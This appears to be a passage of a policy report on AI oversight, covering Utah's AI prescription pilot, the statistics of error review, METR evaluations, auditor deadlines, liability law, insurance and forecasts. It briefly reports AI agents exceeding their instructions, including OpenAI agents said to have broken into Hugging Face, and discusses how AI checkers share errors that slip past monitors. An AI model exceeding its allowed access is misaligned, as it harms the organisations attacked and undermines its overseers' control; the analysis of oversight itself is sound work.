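Most organisations loosen their checks on software gradually and never write down when or why. Utah has an explicit schedule. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health, a telehealth company, begin a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

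- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
- From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes would use up the monthly fee, so physicians could hardly keep approving everything at that price.

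Whether 100 and 500 patients are enough depends on how rare an error one needs to find. If the AI makes a mistake with a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that *n* patients in a row include no mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, set this equal to 5% and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Patients reviewed, no errors found | Error rate ruled out | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 0.1% |
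|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

After 100 patients without an error, the AI could still be getting as many as one prescription in 34 wrong, or about 2.9%. One mistake among the 100 would raise that upper limit to about 4.7%. The second stage is much more informative, but it protects patients less because a patient may already be using the cream when the physician checks the prescription.

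An error rate of 0.6% is probably tolerable for acne, where a bad choice usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, but it would not be tolerable for a drug that can kill someone who takes it with the wrong medicine. A check of 500 cases would more likely than not miss a problem that affects one patient in 1,000.

These limits also assume that the physician notices every mistake. If the physician catches only half of them, 500 cases with no detected mistakes rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. The physician sees the AI's answer and probably agrees with most of its proposals, and Anthropic's testers got worse under those conditions. But reviewing acne prescriptions is normal work for a physician, so the coding result may not apply here.

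The third stage depends on the size of the sample. If the physician checks 20 cases a week, that would add 1,040 cases in a year, enough to rule out error rates above about 0.3% if they all had no mistakes. But a rise in the error rate could take weeks to notice. If a software update raised it to 2%, each week's sample would have only a one-in-three chance of including a mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to Trajectory Labs' test of Claude, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against every model. If all 720 attacks were independent, no successful attacks would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test gives little more information than 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4%.

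The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses several weaknesses in the older cases. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, so patients should not have to bear the whole cost of its mistakes. The company must share data for statistical validation and may give de-identified records to outside auditors whom the state has vetted. Any change to the safety protocol requires a written amendment signed by all parties. HMRC dropped its payroll check after a workshop without telling the board that was about to approve the scheme, whereas a similar change in Utah would at least need the regulator's signature. The state also says that the agreement is not an endorsement and forbids Nolla to advertise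 it as one.

### Tests before release

Testing a model before its release is getting expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that it has also timed people doing. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

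One reason is that somebody has to do the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. When a model's horizon was one hour, the same exercise with one-hour tasks would have taken 100 hours.

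The human times are uncertain too, because so few people attempted each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, found that different assumptions hardly changed the speed of improvement but did change the horizons. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical specialists, by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

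A long horizon on test tasks also doesn't mean a model can be left alone with real work for that long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because the companies and METR measure different kinds of work, but a manager who used the benchmark alone to decide how much to check would probably check too little.

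Models do best on tasks that software can mark, and less well on tasks that someone has to judge. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. So for now, developers can use a model to check another model's commands but still need people to design the tests.

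### Checks by outsiders

The American government may review new AI models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking them for early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period had shrunk to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version. That August, officials and several AI companies went through a framework for evaluating models, but the White House would not publish it, Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model must do to pass.

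Independent evaluators have a related difficulty, because they depend on the company for access. Anthropic gave METR considerable access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR was therefore in a better position than the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who did not know what the departments running Robodebt were holding back, but readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

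On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for more outside checking. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an accord with the administration in September that set no deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and to announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

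All of this is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. The deadline for companies to hire auditors is also, a little oddly, a month before the deadline to have any minimum standards for them to check, and each company sets its own standards.

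## What the cases predict for AI agents

Few rules require companies to test their checks on AI agents the way Anthropic tested auto mode. How much other companies check will therefore depend largely on what checking costs and who pays for the harm when they skip it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models that choice for an economy in which agents can do most work.

### A model of two costs

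Every task in the model has a cost to automate, *c*_A, and a cost to verify, *c*_H. In simplified notation,

*c*_A = *i* / *K* and *c*_H = *wt* / *E*.

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, *K* is the available computing power, *w* is the wage of someone who could do or check the task, *t* is how long a mistake takes to show, and *E* is the checker's experience. Ten times the computing power cuts the cost of automating every task by 90% but doesn't change the cost of checking it. A mistake that takes twice as long to show costs twice as much to check for, because whoever vouches for the work stays responsible until the mistake would show.

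An organisation automates a task if *c*_A is below *w*, and checks the result if *c*_H is below *B*, the most it will pay for verification. These two conditions divide tasks into four regimes. The costs below are invented, with *w* at $50 and *B* at $20.

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a data file | $1 | $2 | Safe industrial zone: automated and checked |
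| Writing a ten-year investment plan | $5 | $400 | Runaway risk zone: automated but unchecked |
| Repairing a leaking pipe | $300 | $5 | Human artisan zone: too expensive to automate, cheap to check |
| Settling a family dispute | $400 | $200 | Pure tacit zone: too expensive to automate or to check |

If computing power increases tenfold, automating the pipe repair costs $30 and automating the family dispute costs $40. Both costs are below the $50 wage, so the organisation automates all four tasks. It still checks only the data file and the pipe repair.

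The paper's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks cheap enough to automate minus the share cheap enough to verify. It rises from zero (50% − 50%) to 50 percentage points (100% − 50%). The starting value of zero is misleading because the investment plan was already going unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the share of tasks that are automated but too expensive to check as the real source of risk. That share doubles from 25% to 50%.

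The harm also depends on how much work agents do. The model puts the amount of wasted or harmful output at

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *v*)*N*,

where *N* is the number of tasks agents perform, *v* is the share of them that people can afford to verify, and τ measures how closely the agents' work matches what people want, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 tasks, *v* = 0.5 and τ = 0.9, *X* is 50 tasks' worth. In the model, agent work grows in proportion to computing power, so a tenfold increase would raise *X* to 500 even if *v* and τ stayed the same.

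Leaving work unchecked can still be more profitable for the organisation, because *B* includes only its own losses. In the simple cost model used for the older cases, *B* is *sqL*, where *s* is the organisation's share of the loss, *q* is the chance that a check prevents the error, and *L* is the loss. Doubling the organisation's share would therefore double what it is willing to pay for a check.

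Catalini and colleagues also show that an organisation's optimal verification budget rises with its liability and the amount of work it gives agents, and falls as the agents become better aligned. It makes sense to check a better model less, provided it has not just become better at producing convincing work.

The paper assumes the shapes of the cost curves and does not estimate any of these quantities from data. "Experience" also has no obvious unit. The model therefore can't show how large the gap is today or how fast it is growing.

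### How well the model fits the older cases

Robodebt fits the model closely. Calculating debts became almost free while checking them cost as much as before, and claimants initially bore most of the loss. Early credit scoring also fits. Lenders soon lost money on bad loans, so *t* was short and *B* was high.

It is harder to explain why HMRC launched without the payroll check, which it could easily have afforded. HMRC was in a hurry, and the model doesn't account for deadlines. Agents may therefore go unchecked in some places where checking would save much more than it costs.

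The older cases also give little support to Catalini and colleagues' argument that experts learn by doing routine work, so automating that work eventually leaves too few people who can check it. Suppose staff gain 1,000 units of experience a year from hands-on work and lose 10% of their total annually, so the total settles at 10,000. If automation cuts the annual gain to 200, the total eventually falls to 2,000, and in their model verifying anything then costs five times as much at the same wage.

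Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, however, went from seven reviewers to thousands in a few years, and HMRC taught its new staff a simplified check within weeks. Both departments were short of staff, but the skills were fairly quick to teach. The argument is probably stronger for work such as reviewing a large change to complicated software, which may take years of programming experience to do well.

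### Where the old pattern should return

In the older cases, checks stayed strongest where the organisation was soon harmed by its own mistakes. They weakened where mistakes hurt outsiders, took years to appear, or stood unless the person harmed could disprove them. The table applies that pattern to some likely uses of agents, and its last column is inferred, not measured.

| Agent's task | Who loses from a mistake | When the mistake shows | Expected checking |
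|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a company's own software | Mostly the company | Often within days | Strong for faults that stop the software working, weaker for hidden security holes |
| Paying a company's suppliers | The company | When the accounts don't balance | Strong |
| Screening job applicants | Mostly the rejected applicant | Often never | Weak |
| Refusing refunds or insurance claims | The customer | At once, but the customer has to contest it | Weak |
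| Planning investments for clients | The client | After years | Weak unless a regulator demands more |

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts because of security risks (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Axios reported that some agents seemed to have exceeded their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*).

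According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in a French trade publication, JPMorgan also warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The bank therefore tightened its own checks while making customers pay for what those checks miss. The cases would predict that the bank would pass losses on to customers, but they would not clearly predict the tighter checks. Those checks suggest that a bank has enough to lose from a security scandal to justify them even when it does not have to refund the money.

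An outsider's power to respond to harm also matters. Last summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The incident soon reached legislators. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects has no security team to trace what happened, and may not know that an agent was involved.

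### When checking becomes cheap

The largest difference from the older cases is that AI can also do some of the checking. An agent might be able to call an employer to ask why someone had left a job, which Michigan's software could not do. Cheaper checking lowers *c*_H in the model and could move many tasks out of the runaway risk zone without any new law.

In mathematics, a proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, but that is usually far less work than following the whole argument. Catalini and colleagues class proofs as "easy verification". Most office work has no such exact standard, and the usual substitute is to have a second model check it.

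A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. In general, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this correlation for 15 models with publicly available weights, which judged the same true and false statements. In one version of the test, it averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With the error rates above, a correlation of 0.36 means that about 2.9% of false claims get past both models, and 0.26 means about 2.2%. Choosing a checker from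 another family helps, but more than four times as many errors get through as independence would suggest.

In the experiment itself, even that benefit almost disappeared. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

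Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Two better models can still let fewer errors through in total. If each accepted only 2% of false claims and the correlation rose to 0.6, about 1.2% would get past both, compared with 2.9% in the first example. But someone who assumed the errors were independent would expect 0.04%, and would be far too confident whenever the two models agreed.

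Adding more models to a panel adds few independent votes. A panel of *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ is worth roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that, on each of three datasets, nine AI judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. By contrast, the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, outperformed every individual judge, although its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 votes.

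People's mistakes seem to be more varied than models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But a human checker's independence helps little if the checker has stopped paying attention, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A second model with blind spots may still be a much better check than a tired person, although it is a poor substitute for a careful person with time to investigate.

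Inexpensive tests can also expose some mistakes that models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so a reviewer can detect the error without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It misses errors where both models confidently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, which are probably more dangerous.

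### Open-ended work and changing models

A fraud model makes the same kind of decision every time, so its owner can at least define its error rate. An agent might write a database query and then negotiate with a supplier, so its error rate depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of routine tasks right and 80% of unusual ones. On a test with 95% routine tasks, it scores about 98%. If users trust that score and start giving the agent as many unusual tasks as routine ones, its success rate drops to 89.5%, although the agent has not changed.

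The agent may change too. HMRC piloted one process and ran another, and a company does something similar when it replaces the model behind its agent. The two models probably have a lot in common, so the old model's clean record is some evidence about the new one, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is until someone tests the new model on the same cases.

Software agents are easier to retest than Indiana's caseworkers or HMRC's temporary staff. A company can save 500 old cases and rerun them overnight whenever the model changes, so revalidation costs little when the right answers are known. Rerunning old cases helps less when someone has to judge each answer, or when the developer has trained the new model on material that includes the test.

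Many buyers of agents also resemble the early lenders, in that they bear the losses from their own systems' mistakes. A company whose agent deletes its database loses money at once and knows whom to blame. This is the best reason to expect stronger checking than in the benefit cases, and in programming, companies have already invested heavily in monitoring. But this incentive protects other people only when the mistakes that hurt them also hurt the company. A shop would soon notice an agent that gave every customer a double refund, but it might take much longer to notice one that wrongly refused refunds.

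### Liability in Europe, America and Britain

If organisations had to pay for more of the harm they cause, *s* would rise and they would be willing to spend more on checks. The European Union has recently moved both towards and away from making them pay more.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product. ActuIA explains that a company that develops an agent or sells one under its own brand will be liable if a defect injures someone, harms their mental health or destroys their personal data, even if the company was not at fault. The company cannot use its terms of service to avoid this liability. But the rules do not cover purely financial losses, so they would not help a customer whose agent paid the wrong person, or someone in the position of a Robodebt claimant whose only provable loss was money.

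In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that might have closed some of those gaps. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make companies more competitive. Stanciuc describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules and Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate now includes harm that agents do during testing, before they go on sale.

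The EU has also delayed parts of the AI Act, including its duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the deadline for such systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into products such as machinery moved to August 2028. Supporters spoke of "burden reduction". The delay is part of a wider package that the Commission said would save €5 billion in compliance costs by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

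This is a new version of an old argument, since the saving is a definite number and the cost of the errors that earlier checks would have caught is not. The delay is not necessarily a mistake, because a badly designed check can cost more than the harm it prevents. Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only gained time instead of fixing the Act.

In the United States, legislators have produced many proposals but no general law on agents' liability:

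- In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft combined audits of the leading AI developers twice a year with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the details from Reuters).
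- In October, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make agents' developers and operators liable, under both criminal and civil law, for hacking incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley is at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House.

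Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on independent testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Six AI companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but for now doing so is voluntary.

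Britain's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not clearly cover software, and the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing it in 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened an older restriction on important decisions made entirely by computer. Organisations can now generally make such decisions unless they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and have a human review it. An individual's main protection is therefore an appeal, but in Michigan about 93% of fraud findings never reached one.

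### Insurance, audits and procurement

Insurers have reason to care how customers check their agents. A careless employee makes one mistake at a time, but in *Arising Out of AI?*, Alan Lyons (2026) points out that one badly adjusted inspection system can pass a whole production run and lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing that risk.

Many insurers have so far covered AI by default because their policies did not mention it. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced optional wording that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Interest in such exclusions has grown, but *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers are split and that most policies still do not address AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned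 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

An insurance exclusion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to check. A large company without coverage has to pay for its own mistakes, so it should check more. But if a start-up with $2 million in assets does $10 million of damage, it can pay at most 20% of the loss, and the victims bear the rest. Ordinary insurance would compensate them, though it might also make the start-up less careful.

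The most promising arrangement is insurance with conditions. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. A monitor that pays for the errors it misses has the same incentive to check carefully as a lender that keeps its loans. Harbor has not yet shown that it can do this profitably. Its insurance would protect outsiders only where its customers are legally liable to them, so insurance cannot replace liability law.

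Government purchasing rules can require stricter checks. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and monitor it afterwards, but agencies can waive requirements that would seriously impede critical work. The details of a contract also matter a great deal, since the strict accuracy limits in Indiana's contract never took effect. A better contract would require human review of a random sample of cases from the first day and a new test whenever the supplier changes the model. Utah's agreement on AI prescriptions comes closer, since the regulator must sign any change to the safety protocol.

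### Five forecasts

These forecasts are inferences from the cases and the law as of December 2026. The probabilities are rough judgements, not the output of a model.

1. **Coding agents will keep a default check.** On 31 December 2027, the main coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will still, by default, put a person's approval, an automated check or a sealed-off environment between the agent and dangerous commands (85%). Their users quickly notice lost work and can switch to a competitor. The forecast fails if any of the three companies makes a mode with none of these protections its default.

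2. **Insurers will start to require monitoring.** By 31 December 2027, at least one of the 20 largest American commercial insurers will sell a policy that covers agents' mistakes only if the customer logs or monitors what the agents do (75%). Insurers pay for errors and have little past data, so they have good reason to ask for records. The forecast fails if none of them has announced such a policy by then.

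3. **Financial losses will mostly stay where they fall.** By 31 December 2027, neither the EU nor the US Congress will have enacted a general law that lets outsiders recover purely financial losses from an AI developer without proving fault (90%). The EU has just withdrawn a weaker proposal, and Congress and the White House disagree about much less ambitious ones. Enactment of such a law would refute the forecast, even if it had not yet taken effect.

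4. **An official inquiry will find a government using AI without knowing its error rate.** By 31 December 2028, an auditor, ombudsman or court in the United States, Britain, Australia or an EU country will report that a public body used generative AI to make or draft decisions about individuals without first measuring how often it was wrong (80%). In such cases the errors fall on outsiders, who often have to disprove them. The forecast fails if nobody has published such a finding by that date. It would fail more convincingly if inquiries had looked at several of these systems and found proper tests.

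5. **Someone will repeat HMRC's mistake with an agent.** By 31 December 2028, an official inquiry or a company's own incident report will attribute serious harm to an agent whose owner had changed the model, or removed a check, without repeating the original tests (70%). Models change often, and the approval for a system rarely lapses when they do. The forecast fails if no such report has appeared. Companies can keep their failures private, however, so the absence of a report would be weaker evidence than a survey showing that most organisations retest their agents after every change.
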